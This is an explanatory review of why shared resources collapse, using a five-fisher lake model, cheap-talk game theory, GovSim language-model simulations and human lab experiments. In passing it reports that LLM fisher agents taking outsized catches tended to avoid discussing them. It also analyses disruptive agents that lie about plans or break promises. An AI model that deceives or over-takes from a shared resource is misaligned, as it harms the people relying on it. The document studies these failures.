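# Overuse and failed communication as causes of collapse in multi-agent commons

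## How a shared resource can fail: overuse and failed communication

In her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2010) defined a commons, or common-pool resource, by two features: what one user takes is gone for the others, and it is hard to keep anybody out. Fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater are the standard examples. Food is not a commons because it is easy to keep people from taking it, and a weather forecast is not one because using it leaves no less for others.

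Groups sometimes ruin the resources they share. The usual explanation is that users took too much, each for private gain. Another is that communication failed, and users who could have agreed on a limit didn't, or didn't keep to it, because someone stayed silent, lied or broke a deal. The difference matters when the group contains a disruptive agent, meaning a person or program that acts against the group's interest. A remedy for one problem, such as a catch quota for overfishing or a better way of communicating for lying, does little about the other.

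### A lake with five fishers

Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every fisher privately decides how much to catch, and all five fish at once. They then see one another's catches and may talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, wrote these rules for GovSim, a simulation in which language models act as the fishers. The rules are equally useful for thinking about people.

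The stock is the amount of fish in the lake at a given time. The sustainable yield is the most the group can catch in a month without reducing the next month's starting stock. If the stock is *h* tons and the group catches *x*, the next month begins with 2(*h* − *x*) tons, or 100 if that is less. The stock does not shrink as long as *x* is at most half of *h*. The sustainable yield of a full lake is 50 tons, or 10 per fisher. At 80 tons it is only 40, or 8 each, so a catch that is sustainable when the lake is full can be too large when the stock is lower.

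The effects of small excesses grow quickly. If every fisher takes 11 tons a month instead of 10, the lake falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fishers empty it in the fourth month. Until then, each drop is twice the one before, because the missing fish would have bred too.

A fisher can gain by taking an eleventh ton, even if the group repairs the damage the following month by equal cuts. Suppose one fisher does this once. The lake then stands at 98 tons. To refill it, the group has to leave 50 in the water, so it can catch only 48, and each fisher gives up 0.4 tons. The one who took the extra ton is 0.6 tons ahead, and the other four are each 0.4 behind. If all five take an eleventh ton, the lake stands at 90, the group can catch only 40, and each fisher gives up 2 tons after gaining 1. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if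 all do so. Defection means taking more than one's share for private gain, or breaking an agreed rule for it.

A coordination failure can look the same to an observer. In a coordination failure, agents end up in a bad outcome even though they would all prefer another one that is also stable, meaning that no agent would want to leave it alone. Suppose that none of the five fishers wants an eleventh ton as long as the others stop at ten, but each would rather fish hard than hold back while the others clear the lake. If they all expect restraint, they all hold back and the lake lasts. If they all expect a rush, they all rush, because anyone who held back would go home with less. None of them wants to cheat, but they have no reason to believe one another.

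Talking might help the fishers, but their messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending one doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff or commit the sender to anything. A fisher who proposes ten tons each has little motive to deceive in the coordination case, but he has one in the dilemma, because he does best when the others believe him and hold back while he does not. Game theorists therefore predicted that cheap talk would make no difference in a social dilemma, but Ostrom reported that her laboratory subjects overharvested less once they could talk. Which situation the fishers are in depends partly on how far ahead they look. As Piatti and colleagues point out, even a purely selfish fisher has to leave some fish if he cares about later catches.

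### Gordon, Hardin and Ostrom

The economist H. Scott Gordon came to the overuse explanation after surveying the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, in Canada, where the number of fishermen and traps had risen substantially but landings had not. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced both "depletion" and "overexploitation" to the fact that the resources of the sea yield no economic rent, meaning no surplus of the catch's value over the cost of catching it. A newcomer joins if the average boat's earnings would cover his costs, and he takes no account of the fish he will draw away from the other boats. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average boat only breaks even and the surplus is gone.

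Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, draws two points from this analysis. First, Gordon's fishers can lose the value of the fishery while the sea is still full of fish. (On the lake, five fishers racing for the same 50 tons could spend everything the fish are worth on faster boats.) Second, a single fisher's restraint is futile because he cannot keep others from entering. Karpoff found the same point in a 1919 report by two US government biologists, who wrote that if one Alaskan salmon canner spared fish for spawning, his competitors would can them.

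Most people know the argument about overuse from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in a 1968 essay in *Science* asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a share of the damage, so he adds another, and the other herdsmen reason the same way. The resulting loss is physical, since overgrazing destroys the grass.

In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin argued that a single "nonangel" is enough to spoil a commons, in two stages. First the nonangel profits at the expense of those who hold back. Then some of them notice that they are losing out, drop their restraint, and hurry to get their share before competitors do. Hardin gave no data for this sequence. If it is right, though, much of the damage may come in the second stage, from people who began with good intentions and changed course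 because of what they saw and expected. It seems the right message could change the result at that point. Hardin doubted this, because he thought herdsmen were generally powerless to prevent the ruin without some means of coercion, however well they understood it. He made an exception for small groups. In the colonies of the Hutterites, a religious people who share according to need, he thought shame could manage the system up to about 150 members, a limit well above a group of five fishers.

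Theorists had modeled the commons as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two suspects are questioned separately. Ostrom replied that investigators keep the prisoners apart on purpose, while the users of a shared resource face no such restriction. In laboratory and field studies, she and her colleagues found that users who can talk, monitor one another and sanction rule-breakers often avoid the tragedy. Bishop and a co-author had already complained that economists accepted the maxim "everybody's property is nobody's property" and so misunderstood common-property institutions that had long been useful.

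Ostrom wrote that many groups have struggled and failed, and that the old prediction of overuse does fairly well where people do not know one another and cannot communicate effectively. This suggests that communication matters, but her successful groups in the field also had rules about who could use the resource and how much each could take, active monitoring, and penalties. An inspector who can weigh catches and impose fines might save a lake even if its fishers never talk to one another. The five-fisher lake also has an advantage over Gordon's fishery because no sixth boat can arrive and undo what the five agree.

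### Three candidate causes

If one of the five agents is disruptive, it may do harm in two ways, both of which end in an empty lake. One is depletion, where the damage comes from the tons of fish the agent removes, whatever it says. The other is communication failure, where its silence, lies or broken promises stop the others from coordinating, and they overfish. Silence doesn't remove fish, so depletion is always the last step. Showing that the group overfished therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is over what triggered the overfishing.

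One of Hardin's own examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether self-interest or failed communication caused overuse. Satellite photographs published in 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa, which turned out to be fenced land with plenty of grass. The owners had divided it into five sections and moved their animals each year, so each section got four years of rest. Outside the fence, where nomads grazed their herds on land that nobody owned, the ground cover was devastated. Hardin attributed this to self-interest on open land. He may have been right, but the ground would also have been bare if the nomads had wanted a limit and had no way to agree on one. Comparing their land with the ranch doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the fence kept out both competing herds and most of the people with whom the owners would have had to negotiate.

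There was also a drought in those years. Herders who kept no more animals than the land could feed in a normal year would have exceeded the limit in a dry one, even without greed or conflict. Miscalculation is therefore a third possible cause of collapse: agents intend to preserve the resource but misjudge how much use it can sustain. In the lake example, a small error is enough. Five fishers who communicate well, agree to take 11 tons each and keep exactly to that amount still have no fish left after the fourth month, because the agreed amount is too high.

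Piatti and colleagues found signs of miscalculation in the language models they tested in 2024. When a model chose a catch on its own, with no group to compete against or talk to, even the best models picked a sustainable amount no more than about 30% of the time. Some of those failures could reflect a preference for larger catches rather than bad arithmetic. Still, models that were better at working out the sustainable yield also tended to keep fish in their lakes for longer, as one would expect if miscalculation contributes to collapse. This correlation isn't proof, because stronger models are better at many things. Miscalculation also makes it harder to tell why communication helps. Fishers who talk can correct one another's arithmetic, so a group that does better after talking may have benefited more from those corrections than from greater trust.

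### Ways for communication to fail

"Communication failure" covers four different things: silence, false messages, broken promises, and messages nobody acts on.

When a fisher says nothing about next month, the others can't tell whether it plans to take 5 tons or 50. An experimenter can silence every agent at once by removing the message channel. That removes much more communication than one silent agent in a group of five whose other members can still talk, so evidence about the first case does not automatically apply to the second. Silence and overfishing also tend to come from the same agent. Piatti and colleagues noticed in their transcripts that an agent with an outsized catch usually avoided the subject. If the fishery then collapses, the overfishing, rather than the silence, may have been the cause.

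An agent can steer the others more easily by lying than by keeping quiet. What it can lie about depends on what they can check. On the five-fisher lake, catches become public every month, so the others would immediately spot a lie about last month's catch, but a fisher can still lie about his plans or falsely claim that the lake can sustain 12 tons each. Ostrom's laboratory groups were easier to deceive in one respect, because members saw only the group's total after each round. They could tell that someone had broken the agreement and could scold the culprit, but they did not know who it was.

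Broken promises are the hardest to classify, because the same act removes fish and damages trust. If a fisher agrees to catch 10 tons and catches 14, the extra 4 tons leave next month's stock 8 tons short, which is harm by depletion. If the other four fishers then decide that agreements are worthless and catch as much as they can, their additional catch looks like harm by communication failure. But perhaps they would have reacted the same way to a 14-ton catch that broke no promise, as Hardin's disappointed angels do. A researcher would have to vary the promise and the catch separately to find out.

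Finally, people can understand a true warning and still ignore it. Suppose someone warns that the lake is down to 60 tons of fish and that the limit is 6 tons each, but everyone takes 10. The cause is ordinary overuse if they would rather have the fish, but failed communication if they ignored the warning because the last two were lies. A transcript of the meeting might look much the same in both cases.

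The evidence comes from several kinds of study. Theorists can work out how each cause should affect a lake whose rules they know exactly. Experimenters can give people a shared resource and vary whether they can talk. Reinforcement-learning simulations, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded, show how far overuse goes among agents that start with no agreements. With groups of language models, researchers can remove the message channel to see what changes, which is called an ablation, or add a disruptive agent. Other tasks involve nothing that can be used up, so depletion cannot explain any harm from withheld information. In field cases, from fisheries and irrigation to shared computing, the causes are hardest to separate because greed, silence and bad estimates usually occur together.

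## What theory predicts for each cause, and how to tell them apart

Suppose four of the five fishers take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 20. Together they catch 60 tons, so the full lake has 40 left after the first month, and those fish double to 80. In the second month the same catches leave 20 tons, which double to 40. In the third month the fishers try to catch 60 tons, but only 40 remain, so they empty the lake.

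Now suppose that nobody is greedy. The five have talked, they trust one another, and they have agreed on 12 tons each because someone got the arithmetic wrong. They also catch 60 tons a month, and their lake also goes from 100 to 80 to 40 to nothing. One fisher who took 60 tons while the other four stayed ashore would produce the same figures again. If the group's total catch is *T* tons every month, and *T* is more than 50, the stock after *t* months is

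2*T* − (2*T* − 100) × 2^*t*

until it reaches zero. Only the total appears in the formula, so nobody can tell from a record of the stock alone who emptied the lake, or why.

A list of individual catches helps more because it shows whether one fisher took 20 tons or five took 12 each. But it doesn't show why the five took 12. They may have miscalculated, each wanted 2 extra tons, or each expected the others to take 12 and seen no point in stopping at 10. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one factor and observe the effect.

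### What the other four can repair

The four moderate fishers can keep the lake from shrinking if they cut their own catches enough, and how much they have to cut depends on when they start. Each row below assumes that they kept taking 10 tons until the month they start cutting, and that the greedy fisher keeps taking 20.

| Month | Stock at the start | Sustainable yield | Left for the other four | Each of the four |
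|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

By month 3 the other fishers have to stop fishing altogether, and even that only holds the lake at 40 tons. The greedy fisher takes 20, the remaining 20 double, and he can take 20 again the next month while the others still catch nothing. If the stock had been 39 tons, it would have fallen to 38, 36, 32, 24 and 8 even with nobody else fishing, and he would have taken the last 8 in the sixth month.

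If the stock is *h* and one agent takes *g*, the others can take at most *h*/2 − *g* between them without shrinking the stock. When *g* is more than *h*/2, the others can't maintain the stock even by taking nothing. The sustainable yield on this lake is never more than 50 tons a month, so an agent that always takes more than that destroys the stock from any starting point, whatever the others say or do, and overuse alone is enough to cause collapse. At 55 tons a month, with the other four taking nothing, it empties a full lake in the fourth month, just as five fishers taking 11 tons each would. If the agent takes less than 50 tons, the stock collapses only if the others also fail to cut their catch by enough and in time.

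One agent has a harder time causing collapse alone in a large group. If fifty fishers share a lake and a fair share is 1 ton, the other 49 can offset a fisher who takes 2 tons by giving up about 0.02 tons each. He would have to take more than 50 tons before they could no longer offset his catch, even by not fishing at all. In a large group, a disruptive agent with an ordinary boat therefore does most of its damage, if any, through how the others respond.

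In the lake example, the greedy fisher's silence also reduces the other four's combined catch by 10 tons if they react straight away. The fishers all choose their first month's catches at the same time, so the four can cut to 7.5 tons each in that month only if he tells them that he is going to take 20. If he says nothing, they take 10 each, see his catch at the end of the month, and start the next one with 80 tons in the lake. They can refill it by taking 2.5 tons each in month 2 and then settle at 7.5. Each of them lands 12.5 tons over the two months, instead of the 15 they could have taken with a warning. After the first month he can conceal less by staying silent, because everyone can see what he has been taking.

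A lie does more harm than silence. Suppose he says he will take 5 tons but takes 20, and the other four, believing him, divide the remaining 45 between them at 11.25 each. The total catch is 65 tons, and the next month starts with 70 tons instead of the 80 there would have been if he had said nothing. Here the harm can be split exactly between the two causes. His 10 tons above a fair share removed 20 tons from the next month's stock, which is harm by depletion. The 5 extra tons that the others caught because they believed him removed another 10, which is harm by communication failure.

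### Why nobody wants to be the one who cuts

The four can save the lake, but they may not do it. A fisher who leaves one extra ton in a half-empty lake loses that ton today. It doubles by the next month, and from then on the group can catch one more ton a month without shrinking the stock again. If all five share the gain equally, he gets back 0.2 tons a month and breaks even after five months. If the greedy fisher takes all of it, the fisher who held back never breaks even.

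Each of the four would also prefer that the other three cut back. In month 1 they have to give up 10 tons between them. Three of them could do it by giving up about 3.3 tons each, and the fourth could keep taking his 10. Game theorists call this kind of problem a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather dig than stay there all night, but would prefer that the other dug. Talk can help the four decide who cuts back, though probably not every time. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analyzed firms considering entering a market with room for only one, where each prefers to be the one that enters. He showed that free, unenforceable messages bring about partial coordination, but not complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict.

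Another reason to refuse is that cutting rewards the greedy fisher. If the others drop to 7.5 tons each, he keeps his 20 and learns that the lake survives it. They may instead keep taking 10 each, hoping the falling stock frightens him into stopping. Bargaining this way is dangerous, since by month 3 the lake holds steady only if the four of them catch nothing. But it means that four fishers who fail to adjust may fully understand the situation.

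### When talk should help

Whether talk can change the outcome depends on how many stable outcomes there are. A one-shot dilemma has only one. If this is the last month anyone will fish, the fish left in the water are worth nothing to any of the five fishers, so each does best to take all he can, whatever the others have promised. A stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, has two stable outcomes, as does any coordination failure, and a message may be enough to reach the better one.

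Repetition can turn a dilemma into something close to a stag hunt. Suppose a boat can land at most 20 tons a month, and the five agree to take 10 each until someone cheats, after which everyone fishes as much as they can. A cheat lands 20 tons this month and 16 the next, when all five rush to fish and he gets a fifth of the remaining 80 tons. An honest fisher gets 10 tons a month for as long as the fishing lasts. If *p* is the chance each month that there will be another, an honest fisher can expect a total of 10/(1 − *p*) tons and a cheat can expect 20 + 16*p*. Honesty is the better choice once *p* is above about 0.68. When *p* is 0.9, the expected totals are 100 tons for an honest fisher and 34.4 for a cheat.

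Rushing from the first day is also stable, because a fisher who holds back while the other four land 80 tons is mostly saving fish for them. So the same five fishers can settle into either restraint or rushing, and a proposal of "ten each, for as long as everyone sticks to it" gives them a reason to expect restraint.

In theory, the effect disappears if everyone knows which month is the last. All five fishers rush in that month. A ton left in the water the month before grows to two, but the five split it, so the fisher who left it gets back only 0.4 tons. He therefore rushes in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Ostrom found that people in the laboratory overharvested less after talking, which is a reason not to take this kind of prediction too literally.

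The argument for talk on the repeated lake also has a weakness. A fisher who promises to take 10 tons wants to keep the promise if the others believe it. But a fisher who has already decided to rush would also want the others to believe that promise, because their restraint would leave more fish for him. The promise is therefore weak evidence of which kind of fisher is speaking. It can still work if hearing it makes each fisher more confident that the others expect restraint.

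Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) explains why messages can carry information even when sending them has no direct effect on payoffs. In its example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and wants to give Sally the one that suits her ability, which only she knows. If she also prefers the job that suits her, because she would be bored or overwhelmed in the other, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from the claim. A listener who acts on a false message makes a mistake, and when the two parties' interests are close enough, that mistake hurts the speaker too, which gives the speaker a reason to be honest.

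In most cases, the sender and receiver have partly different interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a better-informed sender in this situation reports, in equilibrium, only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

In an invented example, one fisher on the lake, the scout, can measure the stock. The others know only that it is between 0 and 100 tons, with every value equally likely. The scout wants them to believe there are 10 tons fewer than there are, so that they leave more for him, and he dislikes missing that target equally in either direction. Exact figures don't work because the others would add 10 to whatever he says, so he would subtract 20, so they would add 20, and so on. But he can call the stock "low" when it is under 70 tons and "high" when it is over.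 The others then guess 35 tons when they hear "low" and 85 when they hear "high." With 80 tons in the lake, he would like them to guess 70. He tells the truth because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is.

The further his interests move from theirs, the less he can credibly tell them. If he wanted their guess to be too low by 25 tons or more, nothing he said would be credible, even in the two-word language. On this theory, honest talk about a shared resource should get vaguer as the conflict of interest grows, so fishers in an experiment who say "we should probably ease off a bit" aren't necessarily failing to communicate.

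Communication may fail even where it could work. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the listener then has no reason to pay attention. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd in cases like Sally's first one, because people who share a language start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message. They also note that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. Neither point applies much to agents that have to learn a language from scratch.

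### Two recent models of signaling

*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates how communication affects a dilemma in which agents learn by copying one another. In each encounter, an agent can give up some of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. Before choosing, it either sends a cooperative signal or stays silent, and its choice can depend on whether its partner signaled, which makes eight strategies possible. Most of the time, the 2,500 agents copy neighbors with higher payoffs, but occasionally one tries a strategy at random, which is called exploration.

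When every agent could meet every other, cooperation failed completely without exploration and barely rose with it. When each agent had about four neighbors, cooperation was highest at around one random trial per thousand updates. Silent defectors were dominant at first. Then agents that signaled, and cooperated only with others that signaled, spread in clusters. Unconditional cooperators spread after them, which allowed agents that stayed silent and defected on anyone who signaled to spread in turn, until the silent defectors came back. Too little exploration prolonged the periods of defection, and too much broke up the clusters before they could grow.

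Five fishers on one lake are more like the first case, since they can't form a cluster away from the greedy one. Even among neighbors, the benefit disappeared when the temptation to defect was strong. The simulation has no stock to run down, so it tests the dilemma but not the depletion of the lake. Its results on the dilemma are consistent with the older theory that talk alone is a weak remedy.

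Communication looks more useful in the foraging model in *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026). Two animals start at a small food source, unaware of a richer one some distance away. They split the food whenever they are in the same place. If both go looking for the richer source, they leave the near one unused for much of the time and often end up sharing the far one. The pair would often do better if one searched and the other stayed.

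Wolfe and Plotkin then added a signal that tells one forager when the other has found the far source. In the setting they examined most closely, both foragers search until one finds it, and the other then settles at the near source. The signal raised their combined payoff at the worst stable outcome by 21%, from 9,357 to 11,362. They also examined many settings in which both foragers searched too much, for three lengths of foraging. The signal removed between 45% and 100% of the cases in which both animals would have gained from a better outcome, but only 8% to 29% of those in which one would have lost from it. When neither animal searched, the signal had no effect because there was no discovery to report.

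The food in this model never runs out and the signal is always true, so the model isolates the value of coordination, which is largest where interests agree. A signal that an animal could fake would presumably do worse.

### Warnings that nobody believes

A group can also ignore a true warning from someone who wishes it well. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, explain how this can happen when everyone is rational. They have climate change in mind, but the argument applies to any group whose members each gain from an activity that harms them all.

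Each of *n* users gains from its own use and suffers damage that grows with total use. Only an expert knows how severe the damage will be. She can tell the users, but they can't check what she says. She wants what is best for the whole group, so she counts the harm to all *n* users, while each user counts only the harm to itself. So even if the users knew how severe the damage would be, they would use more than she would like.

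Users know this about her. If she would want them to cut back no matter how mild the damage was, she would always have a reason to exaggerate, and they learn nothing from an alarming report. Under two mild technical assumptions, Colo and Pommey prove that no warning can be informative whenever

expected severity for one user ≤ *n* × severity in the mildest case.

To see what this means, suppose severity is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4, so that users expect 2.5. With two users, the right-hand side is 2. If the damage is in fact mild, the two users are being more careful than the expert thinks they need to be, and she would like to reassure them. Because she sometimes has a reason to reassure, she may be worth believing when she sounds the alarm. With three users, the right-hand side is 3. Now they are never too careful from her point of view, she never has a reason to reassure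 them, and her reports are worthless to them. Adding more users only makes it worse. (The condition guarantees failure when it holds. When it doesn't, warnings may or may not get through.)

Colo and Pommey also find that as the group grows, the worst cases are the first to become hard to communicate, and any messages that still inform people convey less and less about severe damage. Compared with an expert who cares about everyone equally, one who sides with the users most exposed to the damage is easier to believe, and one who sides with the least exposed is harder to believe.

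This makes it harder to divide blame between overuse and failed communication. In the model, communication fails because users have a private incentive to overuse. Removing that incentive would also repair the communication, but only improving the wording of the warnings would achieve nothing. However, the result depends on there being a single expert, a single decision, and claims that users can't verify. Our five fishers can see their lake's stock every month, so they can check a claim that the fish double by waiting a month and counting.

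### When information speeds up the loss

Good information sometimes helps users consume the resource, although everything above assumes that it protects the resource. *Cooperation and antagonism in information exchange in a growth scenario with two species* (Burgos and Polani, 2015) models two species of bacteria that eat the same food. The environment has four possible states, and a cell survives only if it prepares for the right one. Each species can sense half of the information both need. If one species shares what it senses, the other predicts the environment better and multiplies faster. The larger population has more information to give back later, but it also eats more. Any food left grows by 5% a step, but none grows back once it has all been eaten.

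Burgos and Polani found that sharing information never hurt the species that shared it when food was plentiful, but that a species did better by withholding it when food was scarce. In one case, with food at 1.8 units and each population at 60% of its capacity, the resource and both species survived if neither species shared information in the second of two steps. If either did, both species died out.

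The bacteria exchange information about how to thrive, not about how much they can safely eat, and they couldn't eat less even if they knew. Fishers who tell each other where the fish are would be in much the same position. *Shut Up and Fish* illustrates another way talk can backfire among people. Earlier work had found that fishers who share their catch equally, in groups of the right size, don't overfish, because each has an incentive to slack. When members of these groups could talk in the experiment, they slacked less, put in more total effort and ended up with lower total returns. Removing a message channel could therefore raise or lower the stock, depending on what people were using the channel for.

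### A two-by-two experiment

The cleanest way to separate the harm from overuse and the harm from failed communication is to vary the two causes independently. An experimenter puts one scripted agent in a group of five and sets whether it takes a fair 10 tons or a greedy 20, and whether it talks or stays silent. That makes four versions of the agent, which the experimenter assigns to groups at random. The script is important because an agent that chose its own catch might take more whenever it was silent, and the two causes would then occur together again.

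Let FT be the average survival time of the lake when the agent is fair and talks, FS when it is fair and silent, GT when it is greedy and talks, and GS when it is greedy and silent. Then:

- The average harm from greedy fishing is [(FT − GT) + (FS − GS)] / 2.
- The average harm from silence is [(FT − FS) + (GT − GS)] / 2.
- The interaction is (GT − GS) − (FT − FS), which is how much more harm silence does when the agent is greedy than when it is fair.

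Here is an invented example, in months, for runs that stop after twelve.

| | Talks | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a fair share | 12 | 11 |
| Takes a greedy share | 8 | 3 |

Greedy fishing shortens the fishery's survival by 4 months when the agent talks and 8 when it doesn't, or 6 on average. Silence shortens it by 1 month when the agent is fair and 5 when it is greedy, or 3 on average. The interaction is 4 months, because each effect is 4 months larger when the other cause is present.

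The greedy, silent agent shortens the lake's life by 9 months. Greed alone accounts for 4 of them, silence alone accounts for 1, and the other 4 appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be correctly attributed to either cause separately. Silence shortens the lake's life by 5 months in the bottom row but by only 1 month in the top row, so running only one row would give a misleading estimate of how much silence matters.

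The experimenter can use the offset rule to decide how greedy to make the agent. If the agent takes more than 50 tons a month, the lake will collapse whatever the others do, so communication can't save it and the measured harm from silence will be close to zero. That result would show only that the agent took too much for the test to work. If the agent takes 20 tons, the others have room to respond for the first two months. The design may also understate the harm that a fair but silent agent does if the runs end after twelve months, because any group that would have lasted longer still scores 12. Recording the final stock as well as survival time helps with this.

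The interaction also takes four times as many runs to measure as precisely as either average effect. All three are calculated by adding and subtracting the same four averages, but only the average effects are then divided by two, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large for the same number of runs.

The experiment has to specify what a greedy agent says when it talks. The agent might announce honestly that it will take 20 tons, or it might promise 10 and take 20. An honest announcement gives the others a warning they can use, so GT should be higher than GS. A broken promise could easily make GT lower than GS, which would make the interaction negative. An experimenter who lumps the two together could find no effect of talk because two large effects cancelled out. It is better to test silent, honest and deceitful greedy agents separately. The difference between the honest and deceitful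 conditions then measures the effect of the lie, with the catch held constant.

In this design the other four can still talk among themselves, so its results don't carry over to the GovSim ablation, which silences everybody.

### Taking the fish without the fisher

The two-by-two design still doesn't show how the greedy agent causes a collapse. When it takes 20 tons, the collapse could result from the lake losing 10 tons more than it should, or from the other four agents seeing the greedy one go unpunished.

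The experimenter can separate the effect of losing fish from the effect of having a cheat by removing the same amount of fish without blaming anyone. The scripted agent takes 10 tons, and another 10 disappear from the lake every month from what the group is told are natural causes. If the group doesn't change its catch, the stock will still go from 100 to 80 to 40 tons. If these groups collapse as often as groups with a greedy member, the lost fish explain the damage. If they cope better, part of the damage comes from how people react to a cheat, which is the second stage in Hardin's story about the "nonangel."

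The experimenter can also do the reverse, letting the agent openly take 20 tons and then quietly putting 10 back before the fish breed. The others see the same offense, but the stock is unharmed, so any extra fishing that follows is a response to the greedy agent's behavior.

Miscalculation needs its own control, because neither of these will detect it. The simplest control is to announce the sustainable yield at the start of each month. Five fishers who agreed on 12 tons each by mistake should drop to 10 once they know the limit is 50 tons, while fishers who wanted the extra fish will keep taking it. If a group improves as much from hearing the limit as from being able to talk, talking probably helped it with the arithmetic. An experimenter can add this control to all four cells of the design, but it is most useful in the cell where the agent is fair and talks, because any collapse there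 is caused by well-behaved agents.

### Checking that anyone is listening

Agents who exchange sensible proposals might have taken the same catches in silence. One test is whether a message carries information about the speaker, for example whether fishers who say they will take 10 tons do take 10. A separate test is whether the message changes what the listener does. The expert's reports in Colo and Pommey's model, for example, could pass the first test by being perfectly accurate and still have no effect on anybody.

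The second test needs an intervention. The experimenter stops the game just before the catch, keeps the stock and the history as they are, and changes only the message. Suppose the greedy fisher's real message was "I'll take 20 this month." In half of the runs the listeners get that, and in the other half they get "I'll take 10." If the lake is full and they are trying to preserve it, they should take 7.5 tons each in the first case and 10 in the second, so the message is worth 2.5 tons per listener. If they take 10 both times, they are ignoring it. The effect of a message is simply

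average catch after one message − average catch after the other,

with everything else the same. An average can hide listeners who move in opposite directions, so it is worth looking at individual changes as well.

An experimenter can return computer agents to the same saved state and try a different message each time. People remember what they have just heard, so an experiment with people has to give different messages to different groups. Both kinds of experiment should include some messages with no useful content, such as remarks about the weather or lines shuffled in from another group's conversation. If groups do as well with those as with real proposals, they are responding to contact with each other rather than to the information in the messages. Having a fixed program do all the speaking or all the listening can show which side a failure comes from.

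A message can change catches without preventing collapse. If the four others hear "I'll take 20" and cut their catches from 10 tons to 9, the message has had an effect, but the group still takes 56 tons and the stock falls. The listening test therefore has to be used with the offset rule, which specifies how large a response would have been enough.

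## Experiments with people

Experimenters who study talk among people sharing a resource usually allow or prevent it for the whole group. They seldom script what one member catches and says, which the two-by-two design requires. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) questioned the common assumption that a promise someone would gain by breaking is credible only if an outside authority enforces it. The covenant in their title is an agreement, and the sword is a penalty. They studied groups that could talk once, talk repeatedly, only penalize one another, or talk once and then penalize one another.

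*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen 2010, with Ostrom as a co-author) summarized the early experiments. Ostrom reported a very large improvement after people talked, even though they still chose their harvests in private. When people could pay a fee to fine one another, they earned more before counting fines and fees, but in several experiments the cost of punishing exceeded the gain. Groups had a net gain once they could also talk and decide for themselves whether to have fines and how large to make them.

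Fines make overuse less profitable, while talking lets people learn what to expect of one another. Since talking helped so much without changing anyone's payoffs, mistrust was probably part of the groups' trouble. But fines weren't a clean test of the other explanation, that people overharvest out of self-interest. Someone who pays to fine a cheat benefits the rest of the group at his own expense, so self-interest may also keep people from punishing.

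In those experiments, participants made one decision each round about a resource that never changed. A group could lose money by overusing the resource but couldn't deplete it.

### Five people and a screen of tokens

Janssen's 2010 experiment added a resource that groups could deplete. Five people shared a computer screen of 29 by 29 cells, 210 of which held a token worth 2 cents. They moved figures with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect tokens. New tokens grew only in empty cells next to existing tokens, and grew faster where there were more tokens nearby.

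A group that collected tokens as fast as it could would end a four-minute period with little more than the original 210. A group that kept about half the cells full until near the end, and then cleared the screen, could expect up to 665. An empty screen was therefore a sign of overharvesting if it occurred halfway through the period, but not in the last few seconds.

The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played six periods. In three of them, its members could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, they could send text messages before harvesting, pay one token to take two from somebody else, or do both. About half the groups had these options first and the rest had them last.

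Groups that began without either option emptied the screen of tokens within about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Once they could talk, they harvested more slowly and earned significantly more. Many groups agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time so they could multiply. Groups that talked for the first three periods and then lost the chat didn't earn significantly less afterwards. If an agreement can last after communication ends, a member who falls silent after the group has agreed may do little damage.

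Punishment alone didn't help. When groups gained the power to punish in the fourth period, they collected significantly fewer tokens than before, even before subtracting fines. These groups punished about three times a period on average. In a survey afterwards, people who couldn't talk gave fear of retaliation as an important reason for not punishing more, although only 13% of those punished retaliated.

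Talk also changed what people punished. People who couldn't talk fined others for harvesting too fast or having too many tokens, while those who could talk mainly fined others for breaking agreements that everybody had heard.

Groups that could both talk and fine each other collected fewer tokens after losing these options, while groups that could only talk showed no such drop when they could no longer talk. The drop appeared only in groups that had used fines. Janssen concluded that punishing seems to erode agreements. But groups chose whether to fine, so those with a persistent cheat may have punished more and also stopped cooperating sooner.

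### Seeing what others take

People can learn about one another's harvests by watching as well as by talking. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, varied the two separately in 22 groups of five, using the same kind of screen. In nine groups, everyone could see the whole screen and every player's running total. In the other thirteen, each person could see only the area within six cells of their own figure, and another player's total only while that player was in view. Every group had three periods with text chat and three without, with some groups starting with chat and others without it.

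In the first period, groups with a full view of the screen collected fewer tokens than groups with a limited view. Janssen explained this by conditional cooperation, which means holding back as long as others seem to be doing the same. A conditional cooperator who can see the whole screen soon notices the fastest harvester and speeds up. One with a limited view may not notice until late in the period, which gives the tokens longer to grow.

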